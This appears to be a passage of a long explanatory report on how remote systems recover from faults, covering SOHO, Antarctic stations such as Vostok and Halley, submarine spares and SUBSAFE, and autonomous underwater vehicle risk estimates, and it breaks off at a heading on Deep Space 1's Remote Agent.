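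Gyroscope B's exaggerated reading triggered the emergency mode. Controllers found and corrected the wrong setting but didn't notice that gyroscope A had stopped. As they tried to return SOHO to normal operation, the thrusters responded to gyroscope A's meaningless output and started to spin the spacecraft. Gyroscope B, now accurate, detected the roll and triggered the emergency mode again.

Gyroscope A's output suggested almost no rotation, while gyroscope B's showed a significant roll. The controllers decided that B was faulty and turned it off. This left SOHO relying on A, which wasn't running, with nothing to detect the roll. The spacecraft spun faster, its solar panels turned away from the Sun, and it lost power.

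The emergency lasted more than five hours. The board concluded that the controllers could have prevented the loss at any time during those hours by checking whether gyroscope A was spinning. They also hurried to resume normal operations, although the emergency mode existed to give them time.

SOHO's fault protection was right the second time, and people overruled it. That doesn't justify leaving people out, because the emergency mode could not have worked properly in the configuration they had given it. A more autonomous spacecraft would still have had a stopped gyroscope. It would have been safer to have the software confirm that gyroscope A was running before using its output, and to require controllers to have independent evidence before turning off a sensor that had just raised an alarm.

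People also recovered SOHO. Its spin axis stayed fixed in space as it travelled around the Sun, so sunlight gradually returned to its solar panels. In July, the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico and a Deep Space Network antenna located it by radar. It answered on 3 August with a carrier signal. Controllers charged the batteries, thawed the frozen fuel, and pointed it at the Sun again by mid-September. When the last working gyroscope failed in December, engineers wrote software to control the spacecraft without gyroscopes, and SOHO was using it by February 1999.

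### Time, visibility and freedom to reprogram

| Case | Time to act | Evidence of the fault | What people could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1, memory failure | Months | Unreadable data, with no health readings | Commands and software |
| Voyager 1, heater command | Weeks | A missing signal, then a fainter one | Commands and software |
| Schiaparelli | 86 seconds from the error to parachute release | A failed comparison between sensors | Nothing during the descent |
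| Ingenuity, flight 72 | About 12 seconds | Too few features to track | Software and plans between flights |
| SOHO | More than five hours | Two gyroscopes that disagreed | Commands and software |

Having time made it possible to recover Voyager 1, but it didn't protect SOHO, whose controllers acted quickly on a wrong diagnosis. Their signal delay of only five seconds let them do so. Voyager's controllers wait two days for the result of any command, which discourages hasty attempts. But the two teams faced different faults, so the comparison doesn't show that the delay itself led to better decisions.

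Reprogramming helped most when the hardware was sound or had spare capacity. Voyager's engineers could move code because some memory was still free, and SOHO's engineers could replace gyroscopes with software because other sensors could do the job. Ingenuity's team could also reprogram the helicopter between flights, but its navigation camera still needed visible features on the ground to track.

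It is harder to judge afterwards how visible a problem was to controllers. The decisive reading stands out in a report because the investigators already know what went wrong. Controllers at the time see it among many others, and some of the evidence may already be gone. Matsumoto notes that Voyager's anomalies tend to occur when nobody is monitoring the spacecraft, and that later data may overwrite the evidence before anyone looks.

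Schiaparelli's software and SOHO's controllers both had evidence that two sources disagreed, and both relied on the wrong one. Tests that detect such disagreements, including the statistical consistency tests engineers use, can't show which source is wrong, however sensitive they are. Identifying the faulty source requires a third piece of evidence. For Schiaparelli, that could have been the fact that a lander hangs downwards from its parachute. For SOHO, it was whether gyroscope A was spinning, which the controllers could have checked at any time.

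## Antarctic stations cut off in winter

Unlike engineers looking after a distant spacecraft, a winter crew in Antarctica can take a broken machine apart, but nobody can bring a new part until the ships or planes return. Smith (2016), in *Life support*, reports that ships leave Halley, a British station on a floating ice shelf, in March and don't come back until December. Chris Martin, who managed the station's facilities, told Smith that evacuating a space station would be easier than getting someone out of Halley in midwinter.

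### How planners set the reserves

Nearly all the fuel and cargo for US Antarctic stations arrives by ship at McMurdo, on the coast, in late January and early February. The National Academies' *Analysis of Alternatives for USAP Resupply* identifies this delivery as a single point of failure for the whole programme. In 2004–05, ships brought about 32 million litres of fuel, and McMurdo's tanks could hold only about 36 million.

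The National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs the programme, worked out that surviving one missed fuel delivery would require tanks for about 61 million litres and a tanker with 20% more capacity. The reserve wouldn't be ready until three years after the new tanks were finished. By 2019 McMurdo could store three years' fuel, two for operations and one as a contingency, its fuels supervisor told AviationPros for *Fueling Aviation in Antarctica* (2019). A tanker came every other year, so if one failed to get through, the station could use the contingency fuel until a ship tried again the next summer.

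A reserve of one extra year's supplies gives less protection if bad years come together. According to the National Academies, the heaviest ice years near McMurdo were consecutive, because large icebergs kept the sea ice in place and let it thicken. Suppose ships fail to get through one year in 20. The chance that they fail in two given consecutive years is 1 in 400 if the years are independent, but 1 in 40 if a blocked year gives the next a 50% chance of being blocked.

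Planners set food reserves more simply. Australia's stations also get one resupply a year, and Noel Tennant, who advises their chefs, works out how much an average person eats in a year and rounds up. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Feeding the troops* quotes him as wanting some "fat" in the stores in case the ship is late or bad weather strands extra people.

Martin described a mark on Halley's fuel tank below which everyone would have to go home. The fuel had come close to the mark but never reached it. Such a mark is useful only if people can still leave when the fuel reaches it, so before winter it has to be set high enough that the remaining fuel would last through all the dark months ahead.

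These methods work because people use food and fuel at a fairly steady rate, and one litre of fuel can replace another. They don't help with equipment, because a repair needs a particular part. The station also needs a working generator to burn its stored fuel.

### Vostok loses every generator

At 4 a.m. on 12 April 1982, fire broke out in the powerhouse at Vostok, a Soviet station far inland. The fire killed one person and destroyed all three diesel engines and their backups within 15 minutes, according to The Conversation's *Building a telescope in the coldest place on Earth*. Gateway to Russia's *How do Russians survive in extreme polar conditions?* attributes the fire to a short circuit. The extinguisher didn't work in the cold, and the crew had no smoke masks, so they couldn't fight the fire with snow.

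Gateway to Russia reports that 20 people were left at the station, while The Conversation reports 19. They lost heat, light and the radio. They also lost their drinking water, which came from snow melted with an electric heater, and they might have died of thirst before the cold killed them. They replaced what they had lost with whatever they could find.

| What they needed | What they made or repaired | Where it came from |
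|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the radio | A worn-out diesel generator, running again after a few hours' work | A disused drilling rig nearby |
| More electricity | A scrapped diesel engine, restored over two months | Under the snow near the station |
| Heat | Five extra stoves | Gas cylinders |
| Light | Candles | The geophysicists' paraffin and asbestos rope |

Near a stove the temperature reached 25–30°C, but two metres away it was freezing.

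People in Moscow helped the crew find the second engine by assembling mechanics who had wintered at Vostok and remembered where it was buried. But the crew could ask for that help only after they had repaired the first engine and powered the radio. When a fault also cuts off communication, a crew or an onboard system has to manage the first step of the recovery alone.

Gateway to Russia writes that the crew chose to stay. The Conversation says that rescue was impossible for eight months because aircraft fuel and hydraulic systems freeze in the Antarctic winter. A tractor from the coast reached the survivors after 227 days. Both sources are popular accounts, not official investigations, so details such as the cause of the fire are less certain than the loss of the generators.

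Neither engine was listed as a spare. A spacecraft designer trying to save mass would have discarded both, and a new station would have had less old equipment than Vostok, which opened in 1957. The crew's survival is a good argument for keeping tools and adaptable materials.

Later station designs keep backup generators apart from the main ones. The new Vostok station's design has four main generators and two backups in a separate location, according to the Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute's *Science and Projects*. At the South Pole, the winter crew of about 42 can seal off one half of the main building after a critical power failure. The National Science Foundation's *South Pole Station Master Plan* (2025) lists an emergency generator, beds and a dining area in that half, enough to support the crew until help comes.

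Growing demand can use up backup capacity before any equipment fails. Z-Fids' *Halley Bay*, on a website about Halley's history, describes an earlier station there, in the 1960s, with three generators in one hut. The plan was to run one, hold the second on standby and leave the third free for servicing. As the living huts broke up and became harder to heat, the crew had to run two at once, so they had no standby whenever one was being serviced.

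### A leaking pipe at Halley VI

Halley VI, the current Halley station, lost electricity and heating for 19 hours on 30 July 2014, with 13 people inside. Coolant had leaked from the heating system's main pipe, and the generators overheated and shut down. These details come from statements by the station's operator, the British Antarctic Survey (BAS), collected in Z-Fids' *The Great Power Down* (2014). According to Gizmodo Australia, an engineer at Halley said the station recorded its lowest ever temperature, −55.4°C, during the emergency.

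Halley's engines supply both heat and electricity. This saves fuel, which is valuable at a station that gets one delivery a year. But because of this design, a leak in the heating system in 2014 stopped the electricity too. An extra generator cooled through the same pipe wouldn't have helped.

The crew restored power and some heating but couldn't repair the pipe, so they drained the coolant. They turned off all the scientific instruments except those needed for weather forecasts and used the electricity to heat the living quarters. They kept the power load steady while testing and restarting other systems, and prepared outlying buildings in case the power failed again. In effect, they put the station into safe mode by hand. Nearly six weeks after the failure, the chef wrote that his colleagues were still watching the generators around the clock.

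Unlike the Vostok crew, they had good satellite communications throughout, so engineers in Cambridge could advise them from the start. But the engineers couldn't replace the pipe remotely, and most of the scientific work had to wait until summer.

It is harder to establish what BAS changed afterwards. In its statements, BAS said it was rescheduling the summer's engineering work but didn't describe a permanent repair. When Smith wrote about the subject two years later, engineers in Cambridge could monitor Halley's engines and electrical loads remotely, and the station kept its standby generator warm because a cold start would damage it. Three technicians lived on site, one each for electrical, mechanical and power-generation work. Smith doesn't link these arrangements to the 2014 failure, and some may predate it.

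### The South Pole's only doctor

In 1999 Jerri Nielsen, the only doctor among 41 people at the South Pole, found a lump in her breast after the last plane had left. She dates the discovery to March in Oncology News International's *Physician Recalls Breast Cancer Battle at the South Pole*, while Deseret News' *U.S. crew rescues doctor from South Pole* (1999) dates it to June. By her account, she told only one friend at the station for three months, so she told the station's head around June, which may explain the difference.

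Nielsen was the doctor anyone else with a lump would have gone to, so her illness threatened everyone's medical care. She was also the person best placed to notice and report it. She prepared for the station to lose her by packing supplies into labelled kits and highlighting pages copied from medical books. She also trained colleagues to use the X-ray machine and set up drips, telling them only that she needed assistants.

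A carpenter and a welder helped her take a sample of the lump, but the stain for examining it was too old to work. Fresh stain had been aboard a supply plane that failed to land in February. In July, an aircraft dropped new stain and chemotherapy drugs. A computer technician connected a camcorder to a 50-year-old microscope, and pathologists in the United States confirmed the cancer from the images she sent.

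Kathy Miller, a cancer specialist in Indiana, directed the treatment by satellite. The welder put in the drips, and a mechanic and a machine operator gave the drugs. The link sometimes failed, and some of the drug leaked into Nielsen's arm, but the tumour shrank. In September it started growing again, and a second set of drugs made her very ill.

Miller could advise over the link, and the airdrop delivered materials without a landing. Neither could replace a working doctor at the station, so the NSF decided to fly Nielsen out and bring in another doctor. The plane landed on 16 October at −50°C, slightly colder than the temperature at which its hydraulics become hard to handle. The pilot rated the risk "eight or nine out of 10".

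Nielsen's treatment worked as well as it did partly because people had months to act on her cancer. If the station's only doctor had suffered a burst appendix or a severe injury, they would have had hours or days, and an airdrop would have come too late. A second doctor would help in some of those cases, though both could catch the same infection.

Midwinter rescue has since become possible for a few people. In June 2016, a small ski-equipped plane flew about 1,500 miles from the British station at Rothera to the South Pole and brought out two patients. A second plane waited at Rothera in case the first needed rescuing. The operation took nine days, including waits for good weather, according to the U.S. Antarctic Program's *South Pole Medical Evacuation Flight* (2016). Planners can now count on people to attempt a rescue flight, but they can't count on it arriving by a particular date.

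### Running Halley without a winter crew

The British Antarctic Survey stopped keeping a winter crew at Halley in 2017 because of a growing crack in the ice shelf. It moved the station away from the crack, but decided it couldn't rescue a crew in winter if the ice broke off. The existing diesel generators couldn't run unattended for more than a few weeks, according to Live Science's *'Ghost Base' Perched on a Growing Ice Chasm*. The instrument that measures the ozone layer therefore stayed off for the winters of 2017 and 2018.

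The British Antarctic Survey (BAS) used a micro-turbine, a small jet-like engine that drives a generator. According to BAS's *Halley Automation*, its engineers chose the Capstone C30, which can produce up to 30 kilowatts, because it needs servicing only about every 8,000 hours. Before shipping it, they tested it with a device that simulates the electrical load it would carry.

The turbine sits in a temperature-controlled container with a 2,000-litre fuel tank. Pumps refill this tank from larger ones outside, through filters and remotely operated valves, and float switches sense the fuel level. The system ran for 136 days, from 9 February to 24 June 2019, and refuelled itself 81 times, according to *Engineers automate science from remote Antarctic station* (2019). At the stated consumption of about 6 litres an hour, each refill averaged about 240 litres. A full tank would last nearly two weeks,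 so a failed pump wouldn't stop the turbine at once.

Engineers in Cambridge monitor the station's readings and webcam pictures. If they suspect a leak, they can shut off parts of the fuelling system to protect the ice from a spill that nobody is there to clean up. If the fuel stays off for too long, the turbine stops and the British Antarctic Survey loses data. If people were inside, shutting off the fuel could also leave them without heating.

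Thomas Barningham, who managed the project, told Live Science that he could send a restart command within 24 hours. The restart may have to happen quickly, because the container would be cooling. The warning about cold starts that Smith reported was about Halley's standby generator, and the turbine may not have the same weakness.

A nine-month winter is about 6,600 hours, so the 8,000-hour service interval leaves a margin of about 1,400 hours, or 58 days. But a service interval is a maintenance schedule and doesn't measure the chance of a failure before maintenance is due. If the turbine failed at random once every 8,000 hours on average, it would have a 44% chance of running through the winter without a failure. For a 90% chance, the average time between failures would have to be about 63,000 hours, or seven years.

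Mike Rose, head of engineering at the British Antarctic Survey (BAS), compared the Halley project to designing a satellite, with "multiple redundant components". But the turbine that powered the base had no backup in 2019. David Vaughan, then BAS's director of science, told BBC News that if it failed, "we lose all power" (*'Jet in a box' powers remote Halley Antarctic base*).

The British Antarctic Survey's poster on the project lists adding a standby turbine as the next phase, but its web page *Halley VI Research Station*, archived in July 2026, still mentions only one turbine. A second turbine would protect against a worn bearing in the first, but not against contaminated fuel, or against drifting snow if the two shared an air intake.

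The published record is encouraging but incomplete. In 2019, the turbine powered about 80% of Halley's normal experiments. During the 2021–22 summer, engineers installed a more advanced fuelling system and better leak sensors, according to MercoPress' *Automation in place at BAS Halley VI Research Station* (2022). The poster describes the turbine as operating successfully since 2019, and British Antarctic Survey's *From tsunamis to sheathbills* (2026) reports that Halley's equipment still gathers data all year.

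None of these accounts gives the number of shutdowns or the hours of data lost, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them. "Operating successfully" could include stops followed by remote restarts. Even if the turbine had run through all seven winters from 2019 to 2025 without stopping, the chance of a failure in any one winter could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence.

### What an uncrewed system can copy

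Much of the project's success came from running a station that needed less than a crewed one. In 2019, the automated station used about a tenth of the fuel that a crewed one would have burned over the same period. BAS also gave up some of the science. Its engineers judged in 2017 that they couldn't automate the weather-balloon launches, and in 2019 they still couldn't run the station's two large radars remotely.

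Designers of other remote systems could also copy BAS's use of separate power supplies. Some of Halley's field instruments run on their own small solar or wind systems. In 2017–18, BAS tested a methanol fuel cell that, with solar panels, would supply about 100 watts to individual experiments. It planned to use the cell first to power an instrument that measured ozone by a second method. That instrument could keep running if the turbine stopped.

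Uncrewed systems can't yet do what the Vostok crew did. Software could keep a record of every discarded engine and gas cylinder, and might suggest making a stove, but someone would still have to dig the engine out of the snow, drag it inside and judge by eye which parts were worth saving. In 2014, Halley's crew had to find a leak and drain a heating system that nobody had designed for remote repair.

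People also return to Halley every summer. When they arrived for the 2025–26 season, they found deep snow and had to raise the station twice on its hydraulic legs to keep it from being buried. The turbine therefore has to last only from one summer to the next, when people can replace worn parts and fix problems its designers didn't expect.

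## Submarines on patrol and vehicles under ice

Unlike Halley's winter crews, a submarine crew can usually surface or go home, but doing either may mean abandoning the mission. Until they reach port, the crew have only the parts they sailed with.

### Which spares a submarine carries

The US Navy gives each vessel a list of the spare parts it should carry. Planners choose the parts based on how often each one fails across the fleet and how much the vessel depends on it. They don't try to cover every breakdown, because that would take a second set of all the machinery. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, divides the work into assessing readiness, choosing the spares and revising the list during the ship's life.

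A 2011 U.S. Navy instruction told planners to meet set readiness targets at the lowest possible cost. One such target is operational availability, the fraction of time that equipment is fit for use:

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

A submarine on patrol that runs out of a spare part must wait until it gets home for another. Suppose a pump runs for 2,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to replace. With a spare aboard, the pump is available 99.5% of the time. If the crew must wait another 30 days for a spare, availability falls to 73%.

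This method works poorly for parts that nobody expects to fail, because a planner has little reason to stock a spare for a part that should outlast the submarine. From analysis and testing, engineers expected some parts of the Navy's Virginia-class attack submarines to last 33 years. Some corroded early because dissimilar metals were in contact, the Navy told The Day for its article *U.S. Navy's deadliest new subs are hobbled by spare-parts woes*. The engineers had not predicted this corrosion in some operating environments.

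A crew without the right spare can try to repair the broken part or make a substitute. They may be able to bypass it, for example by using a standby pump. Otherwise they can leave the equipment off and accept a limit, such as a lower speed or a shallower depth. If that isn't safe, they have to return to port.

In port, maintainers can also take the part from another submarine. GAO (2023), the US Congress's audit office, found that this practice, known as cannibalisation, increased across ten classes of Navy ship between 2011 and 2021. So did maintenance delays and reports of failures that impaired a ship's main missions. In 2025 the auditors found maintainers taking parts from other submarines to repair Virginia-class boats, according to Task & Purpose. Submariners also told GAO that they tended to receive some parts only if their boat was next in line to deploy.

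Cannibalisation gets one submarine to sea sooner but leaves another incomplete, and it adds work because somebody has to remove the part and later replace it. The US attack submarine fleet lost more than 15,000 operational days to maintenance delays and idle time over ten years, according to Baird Maritime's *US Navy incurred over $3b in additional costs*. That is equivalent to about four submarines being unavailable for the whole ten years. Parts shortages caused only some of this lost time.

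### Patrols that outlast their stores

Britain always keeps at least one of its four nuclear-armed Vanguard-class submarines at sea. The boat on patrol has to stay out until another is ready to relieve it. In March 2025, one came home after 204 days. Navy Lookout's *Royal Navy Vanguard-class submarine comes home after breaking the record* (2025) reported significant delays in preparing its relief and eight consecutive patrols of more than five months. Another boat returned in April 2026 after 205 days, according to Forces News' *Record-breakers*.

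Royal Navy (2026) confirms that this submarine completed its mission and returned on 18 April with its crew of 140. The figure of 205 days comes from media reports, according to Navy Leaders' *PM, First Sea Lord, and Defence Secretary Welcome Returning Royal Navy SSBN* (2026). The campaign group CND called this patrol the ninth in a row to exceed five months. But the Royal Navy's *Warm welcome home for latest deterrent patrol* (2025) records another return in October 2025, so CND's count doesn't quite match Navy Lookout's.

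Navies keep patrol plans secret, so the best public clue to a patrol's planned length is how much food the submarine is designed to store. Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025) cites media reports that put this at three to four months' worth. Crews can pack extra food into other spaces, so the submarine may have carried more. Submariners and military experts told The Sunday Post that food began to run out on one long deployment while the crew waited for a replacement boat. They also said that maintainers were taking parts from other submarines, the same practice the US auditors found, though interviews are weaker evidence than an audit.

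A longer patrol also uses up more spares. If a patrol lasts twice as long as planned, the five spares in the earlier example have to cover four expected failures instead of two, and the chance that they are enough falls from 98.3% to about 79%.

UK Defence Journal attributes the long patrols to maintenance that takes longer than planned, partly because ageing submarines develop more unexpected defects. If the relief boat is late, the one at sea runs its machinery for longer and probably comes home needing more work, which could delay its next patrol. Carrying more food would help the crew through a long patrol but wouldn't get the relief boat ready any sooner.

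### What the loss of Thresher revealed

USS Thresher, a US nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a seawater pipe had most likely burst in the engine room. Spray from the leak would have short-circuited electrical panels, shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion.

The crew then had to blow the ballast tanks, forcing out the water with compressed air so that the submarine would rise. Later tests on a sister submarine showed that moisture in the air could freeze and block the pipes. Propulsion and the ballast tanks were separate ways to reach the surface, but the leak disabled propulsion and the ballast system had a hidden fault.

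Inspectors had found signs of the first weakness during Thresher's last overhaul. They used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure, and 14% were below standard. If those joints were typical, about 400 of the untested ones were also below standard. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, Vice Admiral Bernard Austin, who led the court, told Congress that workers had treated design criteria outside the nuclear plant as goals rather than requirements.

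The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that, for an earlier deep dive, officers decided to run the reactor's main coolant pumps at high speed so that the submarine could reach shallower water quickly if it flooded. Lower sea pressure there would make it easier to blow the tanks. They kept this policy for the fatal dive. According to testimony to the court, running the pumps at low speed would have limited the submarine's speed but used less electrical power. The setting meant to help the crew escape a flood therefore made the reactor need more electricity, which a flood could cut off.

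The order of events remains uncertain. Some analysts doubt that flooding came before the reactor shutdown, because underwater listening stations recorded no evidence of it, 19FortyFive reports. The hull's implosion left too little machinery intact to settle the question. A volunteer research team has since studied more than 4,000 declassified pages and concluded that several factors contributed to the loss, and that the safety programme the Navy created afterwards could have prevented it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

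### How SUBSAFE controls departures

The Navy set up this programme, SUBSAFE, later in 1963. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office held authority over its technical requirements, described it to Congress in 2003. Its only purpose is to keep the sea out and to make sure that the submarine can recover if water gets in. It covers the hull, the pipes exposed to sea pressure and the systems needed to surface. It does not address whether the submarine can complete its mission.

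Before the Navy certifies a submarine to dive to its test depth, builders must supply recorded evidence that its design, materials, construction and tests meet the requirements. An inspector's assurance that a joint looks sound isn't enough. Once the submarine is in service, anyone who opens a certified system must record what they disturbed, how they restored it and how they tested the result. Crews and shipyards must also repeat certain inspections at set intervals.

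When a part doesn't meet the requirements and can't easily be replaced, the manager responsible for the submarine's cost and schedule can't decide alone to accept it. A separate technical authority must assess it and can reject it, require a repair, or approve it with conditions, such as a depth limit. This guards against treating a waived defect as normal, a habit that Leveson and Katz criticised.

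The rules also affect repairs at sea. A crew might stop a leak with an improvised fitting, but without material records and a pressure test they can't show that the pipe is safe at full depth. They can keep the submarine shallower until someone has shown this, which limits what it can do but avoids relying on a repair that nobody has properly checked.

Between the start of the First World War and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, according to NAVSEA. It has since lost only one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 for unknown reasons and was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy states that no certified submarine has been lost.

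Chance is a poor explanation for this record. The Navy lost three submarines outside combat between the end of the Second World War and 1963, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2026. But its submarines, training and navigation also changed during those decades, and no comparable fleet went without SUBSAFE, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the programme. The loss of Scorpion doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows whether certification would have saved it. The count also excludes damage in port, such as the 2012 shipyard fire that led the Navy to scrap USS Miami.

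### When surfacing is the wrong response

SUBSAFE protects a crew's ability to reach the surface. Autonomous underwater vehicles, robots that follow a programmed route without a cable, also usually rise to the surface when something goes wrong, so that they can transmit their position and wait for a ship. A vehicle that rises beneath an ice shelf, which is typically about 180 metres thick at its seaward edge, gets stuck against the ice and cannot signal for help.

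Britain's Autosub2 disappeared under the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica in February 2005. It had completed 166 missions, according to Oceans Wormley, but this was only its second mission under an ice shelf. Fazackerley (2005), in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, reported that the robot got into trouble and tried to surface while under 200 metres of ice.

The official inquiry was less certain. In *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, Strutt (2006) judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. Either could have made the vehicle rise, because engineers usually make these vehicles slightly buoyant so that they float up when the power fails.

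Without the vehicle, the inquiry couldn't identify the actual cause, so its experts estimated how likely each kind of error was to have been the source:

| Possible source of the failure | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Manufacture or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

The experts had to agree on each figure as a group, so they may have disagreed more than the precise numbers suggest. The figures were still useful for deciding what to improve, and Strutt recommended particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring. The inquiry also examined how the team worked, which it could do without recovering the vehicle. It found sound engineering practice but no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk, which it called a major management weakness.

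In January 2009, Autosub2's successor, Autosub3, hit the ice after its collision avoidance failed 55 km inside the cavity beneath the floating end of Pine Island Glacier. It abandoned its mission and navigated back to a meeting point in open water. Heading for open water is a better rule than rising, but it works only if the propeller, steering and navigation still work and the battery has enough charge. A vehicle that loses propulsion under the ice has no simple safe mode.

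The University of Gothenburg's seven-metre vehicle Ran failed to reach its meeting point in January 2024. The search team used acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing. The university announced the loss as part of an expedition to Thwaites Glacier, while its later *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* places the loss on a return visit after a survey of the nearby Dotson ice shelf.

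On that survey, in 2022, Ran travelled more than 1,000 km under the ice in 27 days. This was impressive but didn't prove that the risk was low. If losses occur at a constant rate per kilometre, travelling 1,000 km without one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to a 26% chance of losing the vehicle on a 100 km mission.

Ran's operators had also prepared for its loss by insuring it, and they still had trained staff, spare parts and launch equipment, according to *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024). They could therefore plan to replace the vehicle, although they had lost the evidence of what went wrong.

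### Asking experts about the risk of loss

After losing Autosub2, the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton wanted to estimate the risk before sending Autosub3 to Pine Island Glacier. Too few vehicles had gone under ice shelves to calculate a loss rate, but Autosub3 had recorded 67 faults over 2,184 km in open water, about one every 33 km. Engineers had tested it hard to expose weaknesses, and most faults were minor, but at that rate Autosub3 would have three or four faults on a 120 km trip under the ice.

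Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, asked ten outside specialists to judge the effects of such faults. Eight of them received descriptions of 63 real faults and estimated the probability of losing the vehicle after each one in open water, coastal water, sea ice and under an ice shelf. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their reasons. The researchers told them that only two vehicles had attempted missions under ice shelves, and that both had been lost. This was relevant evidence, but it may also have raised their estimates.

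Autosub3's abort unit ended a mission after losing contact with the depth controller for 403 seconds. The more optimistic experts put the chance of losing the vehicle with this fault at 2.7% in open water, 67% under sea ice and 73% under an ice shelf. Aborting was a sensible response to lost communication only where the vehicle could reach the surface.

The experts often disagreed. For a fault that sent the vehicle off in an uncontrolled direction, their estimates of the chance of losing it under an ice shelf ranged from 1% to 90%. Over all the faults, one expert's estimates averaged 7% and another's averaged 39%.

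Some of the disagreement among experts came from different assumptions rather than different views of the danger. In one case, the crew had found a loose rudder before launch and fixed it. Six experts put the risk below 1%, but two assumed that nobody had noticed until the vehicle was under way. Brito and colleagues identified 16 places where experts should reconsider their answers, 15 of them because of apparent misunderstandings. But they queried only unusually high estimates, so the corrections would tend to lower the overall risk estimate. They could have missed an estimate that was too low because an expert wrongly assumed there was a working backup.

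The estimated risk also depended on how the experts' answers were combined. A weighted average gave a 48% chance of loss for the uncontrolled vehicle under an ice shelf, while a method based on multiplying the estimates gave 24%. With multiplication, a single estimate of zero makes the combined risk zero, whatever the other experts think. This happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water, so the researchers used the average. They also kept separate models for the optimistic and pessimistic experts, since a single average would have hidden their disagreement.

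### From single faults to a whole campaign

To turn these judgements into a risk for a mission, the researchers adapted a method that medical statisticians use to estimate how long patients survive. Let *Pᵢ* be the probability that fault *i* leads to loss, and *nᵢ* the number of recorded missions still running at the distance where it occurred. The chance of surviving to distance *r* is then

S(*r*) = product of (1 − *Pᵢ*/*nᵢ*) for all faults before distance *r*

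For example, if 20 missions were still running at 30 km and one had a fault with a 50% chance of causing a loss, the survival probability would be multiplied by 1 − 0.5/20, or 0.975.

In the optimistic model, survival under an ice shelf fell by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 km, but by only about 2 points over the next 70. Many of the dangerous faults had appeared early. The team could therefore reduce the risk by running the vehicle in open water first, where a ship could recover it. If it got through distance *y*, its chance of being lost before distance *x* was

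1 − S(*x*)/S(*y*)

With a survival probability of 0.90 at 30 km and 0.88 at 100 km, the remaining risk is about 2%.

The scientists wanted three 60 km and three 120 km missions under the ice, as well as some in open water. The centre's director would accept a 20% chance of losing the vehicle. The first estimates were 53% from the optimistic model and 86% from the pessimistic one. Engineers then redesigned a faulty steering actuator, and the researchers used only the optimistic model to calculate how far they would have to monitor the vehicle to bring the risk down to 20%. The answer was the first 43 km. The 20% was therefore an input to the calculation rather than an independent prediction.

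### Comparing the estimates with later missions

The campaign went ahead in January 2009. Planners had assumed the seabed beneath the glacier was fairly flat, but on the mission that ended in the collision, Autosub3 found a ridge about 300 metres high. The scientists wanted two more missions to study it. The damage was easy to repair, but the team had to decide whether to risk the vehicle again.

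Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, describe how three of the centre's own specialists assessed the new faults. They gave the collision a 58% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf. With these judgements added, the chance of surviving to *r* kilometres became

S(*r*) = exp[−(*r*/3055)^0.5716]

From this curve, the researchers estimated a risk of about 5% for each new mission and 9% for the two together, assuming 100 km under the ice and 48 km of monitoring. But the formula gives 5% only if the 48 km are part of the 100. If the vehicle first covers 48 km in open water and then 100 km under the ice, the risk is about 8% per mission, or 15% for both. The director approved the missions, and both succeeded after a short test without faults.

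Autosub3 covered 510 km under the ice on six science missions and came back every time. This is a weak test of the risk estimates, because even a high predicted risk left a reasonable chance of success.

| Estimate for the planned campaign | Chance of loss | Chance that the vehicle survives |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, before changes | 86% | 14% |
| Optimistic, before changes | 53% | 47% |
| Optimistic, after changes | 20% | 80% |

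The campaign's success is some evidence against the most pessimistic estimate, but it barely helps distinguish between the other two. It also can't show whether the monitoring distance saved the vehicle. Autosub3 collected more data at Pine Island Glacier in February 2014, according to BODC, but the record still lacks the losses needed to measure a rate.

Researchers can learn more from faults than from losses because faults are more common. For a later campaign in ice-covered Arctic waters, they updated the predicted risk using the faults that occurred, and the result differed from the prediction by at most 9%. But the updated risk was also an estimate based partly on expert judgement, so the close agreement does little to rule out errors that both estimates shared.

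Brito and Dawson (2020) used Arctic mission data to examine how well experts could judge whether a repair would stop a fault from recurring. They found that a model that also included the effort spent on the repair was better than one based on the experts' probabilities alone. This matters for Autosub3's estimates, which left out all the faults from one mission because engineers believed they had fixed the cause.

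Researchers at the University of Gothenburg plan to return to the ice with a new vehicle, Ran II. A donation from the Voice of the Ocean Foundation and the insurance payment will fund it, and it should be better equipped than Ran, according to SciTechDaily. The university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* gives a delivery date of winter 2026/2027. Ran II will have no fault history, so its operators will need time in open water to find early faults before they send it under a glacier.

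## Flight experiments with onboard planning and diagnosis

Autosub3's operators had to estimate its risks from the faults that had happened to occur. In a flight experiment, engineers can inject faults they have chosen into a working spacecraft and watch how its software responds.

In May 1999, NASA tested onboard planning and diagnosis with the Remote Agent, a program that controlled parts of the Deep Space 1 probe in two runs, one of about 20 hours and one of six. NASA had launched the probe the previous October to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine. Conventional fault protection usually stops the spacecraft's normal activities and leaves the diagnosis to people. The Remote Agent's developers wanted software that could find a fault, repair it or work around it, and carry on with the mission.

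### Planner, executive and diagnosis engine

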